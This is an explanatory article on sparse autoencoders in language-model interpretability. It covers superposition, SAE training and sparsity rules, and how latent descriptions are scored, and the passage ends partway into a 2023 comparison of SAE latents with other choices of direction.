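# Why sparse autoencoders find interpretable directions, and whether those directions are privileged

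## The problem of choosing directions in activation space

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one to break each state into a few components that a person may be able to recognise. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by examining its internal parts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* and argued that the typical component was interpretable. Researchers still dispute whether such components are part of the network or products of the method. The dispute begins with how to choose which directions to read the network along, a choice that comes before any SAE.

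### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network's units produce a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Activation space is the space of all possible activation vectors. The layer that Bricken and colleagues examined has 512 units, so its activation space has 512 dimensions; layers in large models have thousands. Each activation vector is a point in this space, and a long text produces a cloud of points.

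We cannot look at a cloud of activations in 512 dimensions, but we can project each activation onto a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. To do this, we take the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For the activation (4, 3), the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, while the direction (−0.6, 0.8) gives 4 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.8 = 0. A projection keeps one number per activation and discards everything at right angles to the chosen direction. The choice of direction therefore affects what we can see, just as a bicycle is easy to recognise from the side but looks like a thin upright strip from straight ahead.

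Suppose a layer of two units stores property A along (0.8, 0.6) and property B along (−0.6, 0.8), each at strength 5 when present.

| Input contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along A's direction | Along B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| B only | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns are the first two after a rotation of the axes. Either pair of numbers determines the other, so the rotation neither adds nor loses information. But unit 2 is hard to interpret on its own, because it rises for A, slightly more for B, and most for both. In the rotated axes, each number measures one property.

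The network's behaviour may not determine which directions to choose either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, produces a model that behaves identically but has entirely different axes. This doesn't work in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, because that function treats the units' own axes differently from all others. When something other than the observer's choice singles out axes in this way, researchers call those axes a privileged basis.

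### Neurons and principal components

The obvious directions to try first are the axes of the individual units. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for a unit in a layer where an activation function, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), acts on each unit separately. Some neurons are easy to interpret. Many in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things; a neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

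Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose neurons each respond to a single feature, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which a single neuron either fires or does not, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The loss is lower when the neuron fires on both, so training on next-token prediction can produce polysemantic neurons even where the network has no need to crowd features together.

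Principal component analysis is the standard statistical way to replace a set of axes. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that, and so on. Its only criterion is variance, which is a poor guide to meaning. In the two-unit layer, if A and B come and go independently and equally often, the data have the same variance in every direction, which gives no basis for choosing the directions for A and B over any other pair. If A and B tend to appear together, the first component points midway between them and mixes the two. The method also cannot return more components than the space has dimensions, which is a serious limit if the network stores more properties than that.

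### Random directions and projection pursuit

Statisticians faced the same problem decades ago, with tables of measurements that had too many columns to plot. Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, credit Jerome Friedman and John Tukey with the term "projection pursuit" for searching for "interesting" linear projections of data onto a line or a plane. Friedman and Tukey published the technique in 1974 in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*. It uses a numerical index to score how interesting a projection is, and searches for the directions that score highest.

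The search is necessary because few projections are interesting. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved that under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian (a bell curve), whatever the structure of the data. Roughly, the conditions are that most data points lie at about the same distance from the origin and that most pairs of points are nearly perpendicular.

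The corners of a d-dimensional cube, for example, meet both conditions. There are 2^d of them, each with coordinates +1 or −1. Along any of the cube's own axes, every corner falls on one of just two values, so the distribution is far from Gaussian. A random direction gives a little weight to each of the d axes, and the sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. Someone who picked directions at random would therefore mistake the corners for noise. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) made the theorem quantitative for data of fixed size and dimension. Its bounds imply that the expected number of random directions needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian projection grows exponentially with the dimension. *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) describes the typical projection as a mixture of Gaussians of different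 widths when the points differ a good deal in length.

How far this applies to a given network is an empirical question. For example, if all of a layer's activations share one large common component, pairs of them are not close to orthogonal, and the second condition fails until one subtracts the mean. The result is still useful as a default expectation. A direction that tracks a property present in one input out of a thousand should give values near zero for almost all inputs and large values for a few, and a random direction is very unlikely to produce that distribution. However, a few outliers will also make a projection look unusual, so an unusual projection need not correspond to a concept.

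### Supervised probes

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can find a direction for it directly by training a linear probe. This is a linear classifier that learns to distinguish the activations of inputs that have the property from those of inputs that lack it, and its weights give the direction. A cruder version subtracts the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" and uses the difference as a gender direction.

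Probes often work very well, but they test for a property that somebody has named in advance (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). If that property is poorly chosen, a probe can miss a direction that is there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer was 99%. In earlier work, the choice of labels had made the board state look like a counterexample to the idea that networks store things along directions.

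For a model trained on a board game, researchers can try a few ways of labelling the board and test which labels match directions in the activations. No one has a list of the properties that a large language model represents, and producing one is a large part of the goal of interpretability research. A method that produces candidate directions without labels is therefore appealing.

### The linear representation hypothesis

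All of this presupposes that meaningful properties lie along directions in the first place. Elhage and colleagues call that assumption the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a property that the network itself represents. On the hypothesis each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when features are present with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum

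h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A feature such as "this sentence is sarcastic" may be a complicated nonlinear function of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, for which directions are a natural format. They also point to word arithmetic, where the embedding of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Such analogies work less consistently than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that the GloVe word embeddings reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies and fell below 30% on a larger one.

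The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a claim about how activations are composed, in which the hidden state is a sum of concept vectors. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes it as a claim about how a property can be read from activations, in which the projection onto a single direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

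Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that isn't linear. They propose instead to make the claim about a particular feature in a given model, layer and dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear map plus an offset predicts it from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses that representation is a separate claim, which has to be tested by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Lee and colleagues complain that a good deal of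 work, including work with SAEs, uses the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it on the features and layers being studied.

### The superposition hypothesis

A layer of 512 units has room for only 512 features if their directions are all at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

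Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and only feature 2 is present, at strength 5. The activation is (3, 4), and its dot product with feature 1's direction is 3, although feature 1 is absent. Dot products with overlapping directions therefore don't generally recover the strengths of the features that make up an activation, and a network needs some way to keep the error small.

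A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The probability that its absolute value, the overlap, exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so summing this bound over all pairs shows that a set with no overlap above ε exists whenever N is at most exp(dε²/4). At d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1 and more than 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2, although only 4,096 directions can be exactly orthogonal. The same near-orthogonality underlies Diaconis and Freedman's result on Gaussian projections.

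Small overlaps between features add up when many features are active. If 50 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the typical interference on a reading is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11, so a feature of strength 1 is still easy to detect. If 28,000 were active, the interference would be about 2.6, which is larger than the feature itself. Superposition therefore requires sparsity, meaning that almost all features are absent on any one input.

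Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained networks to compress a list of synthetic features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With 5 dimensions and 20 features that were always active, the network stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. Each pair shares one dimension, with one feature stored as positive values and the other as negative values, and the ReLU separates them unless both are active at once. Shi and colleagues showed that as the two features grow sparser, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of each, while any linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much carries over from toy networks to real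 ones.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. The commentary *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* notes that polysemantic neurons suggest superposition but do not prove it. In the two-unit layer above, A and B have a dimension each and lie at right angles, yet unit 2 is polysemantic because their directions are rotated relative to the units. A better set of axes would fix polysemanticity caused only by rotation, but no set of axes can fix superposition, because there are more feature directions than dimensions.

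### The argument for sparse autoencoder directions

An SAE addresses the second diagnosis. It learns more directions than the activation space has dimensions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. If the linear representation and superposition hypotheses are both true of a network, the network has definite feature directions for the SAE to find. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, but they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

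Treating SAE directions as an account of how the network works means accepting five claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true. For example, Shi and colleagues observe that a feature can be easy to describe in words without being one the network uses.

1. The directions that an SAE learns are interpretable: a short description predicts which inputs activate them.
2. They are interpretable because they are the network's own features.
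3. They do not depend on the particular training run or on the settings that the researcher chose for it.
4. Single directions are the right units into which to divide what the network represents.
5. The model computes with these directions when it produces its output.

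## How a sparse autoencoder chooses its directions

All five claims are about the directions an SAE learns, so they depend on what its training rewards. Training rewards a set of directions if a few of them at a time are enough to rebuild each activation. It uses no labels, and the standard version also ignores how the network later uses the activations.

### Sparse coding

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used an algorithm to learn a set of patterns from natural photographs, so that each small patch of a photograph could be modelled as a sum of a few patterns from the set. The learned patterns looked like short edges at particular positions and angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the match between such patterns and cells in the primary visual cortex as surprising.

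Sparse coding represents each data point x as x ≈ Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are the learned directions, together called the dictionary, and z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. When D has more columns than x has entries (an overcomplete dictionary), infinitely many lists z rebuild x exactly, and the method must find a sparse one. Finding the sparsest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Classical methods run an approximate search for every data point, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE replaces the search with a small network that estimates the coefficients in one pass.

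Several groups applied sparse coding to word embeddings before anyone tried it on the internals of a large language model. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on the SAE in particular, in interim reports on a one-layer model. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published results on somewhat larger models at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues published theirs.

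Bricken and colleagues also tried the classical methods, but they preferred the SAE because it was faster and because they worried that a strong search algorithm might recover information from the activations that the network itself can't access. An SAE has nearly the same form as one of the network's own layers, so it should separate overlapping features about as well as those layers do. This is only weak evidence that SAEs find the network's own features, because a later layer may never read information that it could.

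### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with n entries. An SAE with m hidden units, called latents, computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

and training minimises the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts b, a vector initialised near the centre of the data, so that the latents describe departures from a typical activation. For each latent i, it then takes the dot product of x − b with row i of the matrix E, adds the number cᵢ and applies the ReLU. The result, fᵢ, is the latent's activation value. A negative cᵢ keeps weak matches from activating the latent.

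The second line is the decoder, which reconstructs the activation as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the decoder direction dᵢ is column i of D. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the network's activations are the same kind of sum, with features in place of latents. The SAE's reconstruction has this form whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The loss has two terms. The first, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. It can't select a dictionary by itself, because 2n latents pointing both ways along the n axes of the units would reconstruct every activation perfectly while only repeating the units' values. The second term is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the total activation of the latents. The researcher sets λ, and a higher value makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstructions less accurate. Penalising L0, the number of active latents,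 would be more direct. But a small change to the weights almost never changes that number, so as Barez and colleagues explain, its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't use it.

The L1 penalty can be reduced without making the latents any sparser. If we halve every fᵢ and double the length of every column of D, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls by half, but just as many latents are active. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that one can instead leave the lengths free and multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column, as Anthropic researchers did in 2024. The best solutions are the same up to scale, but the second version is easier to optimise.

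The ReLU also makes every fᵢ zero or positive, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. A property and its opposite therefore need two latents. Dorrell calls this constraint a common but non-essential choice, which reflects the idea that a component contributes in one direction only. The constraint suits networks like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one dimension. If coefficients could also be negative, one latent would represent both features in such a pair.

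### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how sparsity can choose directions when variance cannot. Suppose an activation space has two dimensions and the data consist of three vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

Only one of the three vectors is present at a time, each a third of the time, and their mean is zero. The variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 along the first axis and (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5 along the second, and the covariance between the two is zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 along every direction in the plane, so principal component analysis cannot single out any of them.

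A dictionary made up of v₁, v₂ and v₃ rebuilds the data exactly. Each data point needs one latent with activation 1, so its L1 penalty is 1. A dictionary made up of the four half-axes (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) also rebuilds the data exactly.

| Data point | Cost with v₁, v₂, v₃ | Half-axes needed | Cost with half-axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 1 × (1, 0) | 1 |
| v₂ | 1 | 0.5 × (−1, 0) and 0.866 × (0, 1) | 1.37 |
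| v₃ | 1 | 0.5 × (−1, 0) and 0.866 × (0, −1) | 1.37 |
| Average | 1 | | 1.24 |

The four half-axes have their lowest average sparsity penalty in the position shown, where one of them lies along a data vector. Rotating them can raise it to about 1.29.

No dictionary can exactly reconstruct a vector of length 1 with activations that add up to less than 1, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The activations add up to exactly 1 only when every active direction points the same way as the vector. The three data vectors are therefore the only dictionary of three directions that reaches the minimum.

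A real SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, because allowing some error lowers the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the best encoder for this example has v₁, v₂ and v₃ as its rows and −0.05 as the constant for each latent. Given v₂, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Adding the constant and applying the ReLU leaves 0, 0.95 and 0, so the reconstruction is 0.95 × v₂. The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a loss of 0.0975. The half-axes have an average loss of at least about 0.120, so v₁, v₂ and v₃ are still the better choice. But the activation is 0.95 even though v₂ is present at strength 1. This effect is called shrinkage. In simple cases like this one, the L1 penalty lowers every active latent by λ/2.

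The example works because the vectors appear one at a time. If v₁ and v₂ often appeared together, their sum would be (0.5, 0.866), which also has length 1. Reconstructing it from v₁ and v₂ would incur a penalty of 2, while adding a fourth direction along the sum would reduce the penalty to 1. The penalty favours directions along which data points lie, and these match separate properties only if the properties often occur apart.

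### Training

In the example we could compare two finished dictionaries, but training has to find one from a random start. Bricken and colleagues ran their small language model on 40 million passages of text, took the activations of 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them. A training step then consists of the following:

1. Take a batch of 8,192 activations and compute their latents and reconstructions.
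2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to E, D, b and c.
3. Remove the part of each decoder column's gradient that is parallel to the column, since it would only change the column's length.
4. Change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and rescale each decoder column to length 1.

They took a million such steps, using about 8 billion activations without repeating any.

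For a single activation x, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder direction dᵢ is −2fᵢ(x − x̂), so a gradient descent step adds to dᵢ a multiple of the reconstruction error proportional to the latent's activation fᵢ. Suppose that in the example above one decoder direction starts 10 degrees from v₁, at (0.985, 0.174), and that the encoder uses the same vector, with no constant term. The latent is inactive on v₂ and v₃. On v₁ its activation is 0.985, and the reconstruction error is (0.030, −0.171). One step of size 0.1 on v₁ adds 0.197 times that error to the direction, which after rescaling is about 8 degrees from v₁. Further steps continue to turn the direction until it lies along v₁.

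In a real dictionary, many latents fire on the same activation, and each latent's direction moves towards what the others leave unexplained on the inputs where that latent fires. A latent that never fires gets no gradient, and Bricken and colleagues found that some latents stopped firing during training. Four times in the first 100,000 steps, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and reset each one to point along a single activation. They chose these activations at random, with a strong preference for ones the SAE was reconstructing badly, and some of the final directions started this way.

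This process is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a dictionary that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would have a lower loss. Dorrell shows that the ideal version of the problem, in which the coefficients need not come from an encoder, becomes convex after a change of variables if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 directions for N data points. For 8 billion activations, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ directions, so the result has only theoretical uses.

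The training loop does not use the network's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use a direction's effect on the output as an independent check afterwards. There are exceptions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models, a few of which had a short extra round of training. In that round, the researchers replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and also penalised the resulting change in the model's predictions.

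### Encoder directions and decoder directions

Each latent has two vectors, a row of E and a column of D, and training does not force them to be equal. Separate vectors let the encoder avoid interference between overlapping features. For the feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, the decoder needs exactly those two vectors, but if the encoder also used (1, 0) for the first feature, taking the dot product with the activation (3, 4) would give 3 even though that feature is absent.

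The row (1, −0.75) avoids this. Its dot product with (3, 4) is 3 − 3 = 0, and its dot product with (1, 0) is still 1. The row (0, 1.25) does the same for the second latent. Each row is about 37 degrees from its own latent's decoder direction and perpendicular to the other latent's. When there are more features than dimensions, a row usually cannot be perpendicular to all the other features' directions. It can only keep the interference small, and the constant and the ReLU have to remove the rest.

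In trained SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can point in quite different directions. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reported that the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, in an SAE he had trained on another one-layer model. He attributes the difference to their tasks, since the encoder has to detect a feature while minimising interference from similar ones, and the decoder has to approximate the feature's true direction regardless of interference. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in three latents for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). The latents had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors were further apart, which helped to distinguish the three kinds of text.

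The dictionary consists of decoder directions, but the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. When someone interprets a latent by reading those texts and writing a description, the description is evidence about what the encoder detects. Researchers can test the decoder direction by adding a multiple of dᵢ to an activation and observing the output. The description can be accurate even if dᵢ is a poor estimate of the direction in which the network stores the property it describes.

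The encoder's single matrix multiplication and ReLU cannot always find the coefficients that a full search would find for the same dictionary. Dorrell notes that this gap is partly why researchers have tried other encoders, including ones that run a sparse coding algorithm.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty is meant to limit the number of nonzero activations, but it penalizes their size, so it also shrinks them. Newer SAEs limit the number more directly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the tension between faithful reconstruction and sparsity that all versions face.

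A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, with no λ to tune, but a full stop gets as many latents as a word rich in meaning. BatchTopK keeps the largest k × B values across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, because otherwise a latent's value on one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero.

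Suppose an SAE has five latents, A to E, whose values before the sparsity rule are 6, 4, 3, 0.5 and −2 on one token and −1, −3, 5, 0.4 and 0.3 on another. The rules then keep the following:

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A 6, B 4, C 3, D 0.5 | C 5, D 0.4, E 0.3 |
| TopK with k = 2 | A 6, B 4 | C 5, D 0.4 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | A 6, B 4, C 3 | C 5 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 1, 1, 3.5, 0.2 and 1 | A 6, B 4, D 0.5 | C 5, D 0.4 |

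ReLU is the least selective of these, and an SAE that uses it relies on the L1 penalty during training to push unneeded latents below zero. JumpReLU can keep a weak activation of D while discarding a stronger activation of C, which makes sense if C picks up more interference than D.

Thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually switches no latent on or off, so the gradient is again zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to estimate how many latents a small move would switch, using the activations within a narrow band around the threshold. This makes it possible to penalise L0 itself, and McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared difference between L0 and a chosen target. Rescaling the decoder cannot reduce L0, because L0 is a count, so this penalty does not require unit-length decoder columns as the L1 penalty did. McDougall and colleagues keep the columns at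 unit length anyway.

In the 120-degree example, penalizing the number of active latents selects the same dictionary as the L1 penalty. The dictionary of data vectors needs one active latent per point, while the half-axes need 5/3 on average.

The rules are harder to rank on real models. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs gave the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, but that such gains do not reliably improve performance on later tasks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, find that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that comparing it with JumpReLU on a Gemma 2 model gave mixed results. They also observe that the rules rest on different assumptions about the data. TopK, for instance, assumes that every input contains about the same number of features, which may be false.

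Some training choices explicitly limit which latents the dictionary contains. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire often, and an aggressive setting eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The absence of common latents from such a dictionary is therefore not evidence about whether the network has common features.

### The size of current dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-dimensional layer and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Ready-made dictionaries are now available for much larger models, including the Gemma Scope 2 collection, which covers every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its single-layer SAEs have about 16,000 to 1 million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active at once. In its notes to one part of the collection, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google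 generally recommends the dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a target of 30 to 60 active.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar collection that Alibaba's Qwen Team released for seven of its own models. These are TopK SAEs with k set to 50 or 100, and they have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, which is 16 to 64 times the dimension of the activation space. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an SAE represents each 4,096-dimensional activation with at most 100 of about 64,000 directions, or less than 0.2% of the dictionary.

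## What it means for a direction to be semantically interpretable

A dictionary of 64,000 directions is of little use unless we can tell what each direction responds to. The usual evidence is a handful of texts on which a direction's latent is highly active, and a short description written by a person or a language model after reading them. That description can fit those texts but be wrong about most others, so whether a latent counts as interpretable depends on how much of its activity the description has to predict.

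### Versions of the criterion

A direction is semantically interpretable when a short description predicts which inputs activate it. The description has to be short because a list of every activating input would predict them perfectly without explaining anything.

The weakest version of the criterion is the top-examples test, which a description passes if it fits the inputs with the highest activations. The prediction test is harder, because the description has to hold for all inputs. It involves two quantities:

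- Precision is the share of the inputs activating the latent that match the description.
- Sensitivity is the share of the inputs matching the description that activate the latent.

These definitions treat the latent as a detector for whatever the description refers to. Someone who instead treats the description as a prediction of the latent's behaviour will swap the two terms. A stricter prediction test also requires the description to predict how strongly the latent fires.

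Under the output test, the description should also predict how the network's output changes when someone changes the latent's activation. Bricken and colleagues ask for both a description of the activating inputs that makes sense on a diverse dataset, including artificial examples written to test it, and downstream effects that are consistent with that description.

A latent can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent that activates mostly on apostrophes and more weakly on other punctuation. "Apostrophes" is therefore a precise description but not a sensitive one, because the latent misses many apostrophes, including those in "I'll" and "don't", which other latents cover. On the output side, subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation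 mainly lowers the network's score for "s" as the next token, which makes sense for a latent that helps to complete words like "let's".

The top-examples test leaves much more open. An early online discussion of SAEs considered a latent whose top tokens included "vs", "differently", "compared" and "greater". One participant thought its function was obvious, but another replied that it might detect those words in any context, comparisons in general, or something that only happens to involve such words, such as the completion of discussions about shopping lists. The list of tokens fits all three accounts. Testing the latent on "Ann is taller than Bob" would help to separate the first two, since the sentence makes a comparison without using any of the listed words. The third is a claim about the latent's role in the network, so it calls for the output test.

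### Automated scoring

Nobody can check tens of thousands of descriptions by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated procedure for neurons, which SAE researchers soon adopted. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text, record the latent's activations and collect passages on which it fires.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
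3. Give the description to a language model acting as the scorer, and have it predict the latent's activations on other passages.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score near 0 means that they are useless. Cunningham and colleagues print the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, an arbitrary selection:

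| Description by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The best of the five descriptions accounts for about a third of the variation in its latent's activations, and the description of legal terms for about 4%, though all five sound plausible. These figures are squared correlations, which give the share of variance that a linear prediction accounts for.

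Later versions of the procedure give the scorer an easier task. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) uses three scores, each with a chance level of 0.5. For the detection score, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the latent, and for the fuzz score, whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. The embedding score needs no scorer and measures whether the description is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others. The scores can disagree in informative ways. For example, if a latent fires only on percent signs in financial news and the description is "financial news", the detection score should be high and the fuzz score low.

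None of these three scores tests whether a description predicts how strongly a latent activates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the scorer one passage with low activation, one with medium and one with high, and count how often it ranks all three correctly. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They tried the method on 80 artificial latents, each with a correct description and one that swapped the medium and high cases. The ranking score was higher for the correct description on all 80 latents. A score based on predicting activation levels was higher for the correct description on 67, and no score based on yes-or-no questions was higher for it on more than 22.

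Every score also depends on how good the explainer is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that tests and revises its descriptions of latents. For each description, a language model writes texts that should activate the latent and near misses that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two groups. Across 100 latents, revision raised this score from 82.1% to 91.4%. The latents did not change, so a low score may mean only that nobody has found the right description yet.

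### The base-rate problem

The choice of test passages can matter even more than the choice of explainer, because most latents rarely fire. Suppose a latent fires on one input in 10,000. A researcher tests its description on 50 inputs that activate the latent and 50 that do not, and the scorer is right 90% of the time in each group. At the same error rates, a million ordinary inputs would divide as follows:

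| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer judges that the input matches | 90 | 99,990 | 100,080 |
| Scorer judges that it does not | 10 | 899,910 | 899,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 90%, since 90 of the 100 activating inputs match the description. The sensitivity is 90/100,080, or about 0.09%. Only about one in a thousand matching inputs activates the latent, even though the description was right 90% of the time on the test.

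For sensitivity to reach 50% in this example, the scorer could wrongly match at most 90 of the 999,900 inactive inputs, or about one in 11,000. A test with 50 inactive inputs is too small to measure a rate that low. If the true rate were 1%, the scorer would make no mistakes on 50 inactive inputs about 60% of the time, even though the sensitivity would be below 1%.

Testing on random inputs does not solve the problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens would include none of these mentions 99% of the time. The description "Socrates" would then look perfect, as would any other description that led the scorer to answer "no" every time.

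Near misses are more informative than random inactive inputs because an overly broad description is most likely to fail on them. But the success rate on near misses does not give the sensitivity on ordinary text unless we also know how common near misses are.

### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

An imperfect score can still be useful for comparing sets of directions if they all go through the same test. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and compared the latents with four alternatives: the axes of individual units, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to make the data's projections onto them as statistically independent as possible). They scored 150 directions of each kind with the correlation method. The SAE dictionaries had twice as many latents as the activation space had dimensions.

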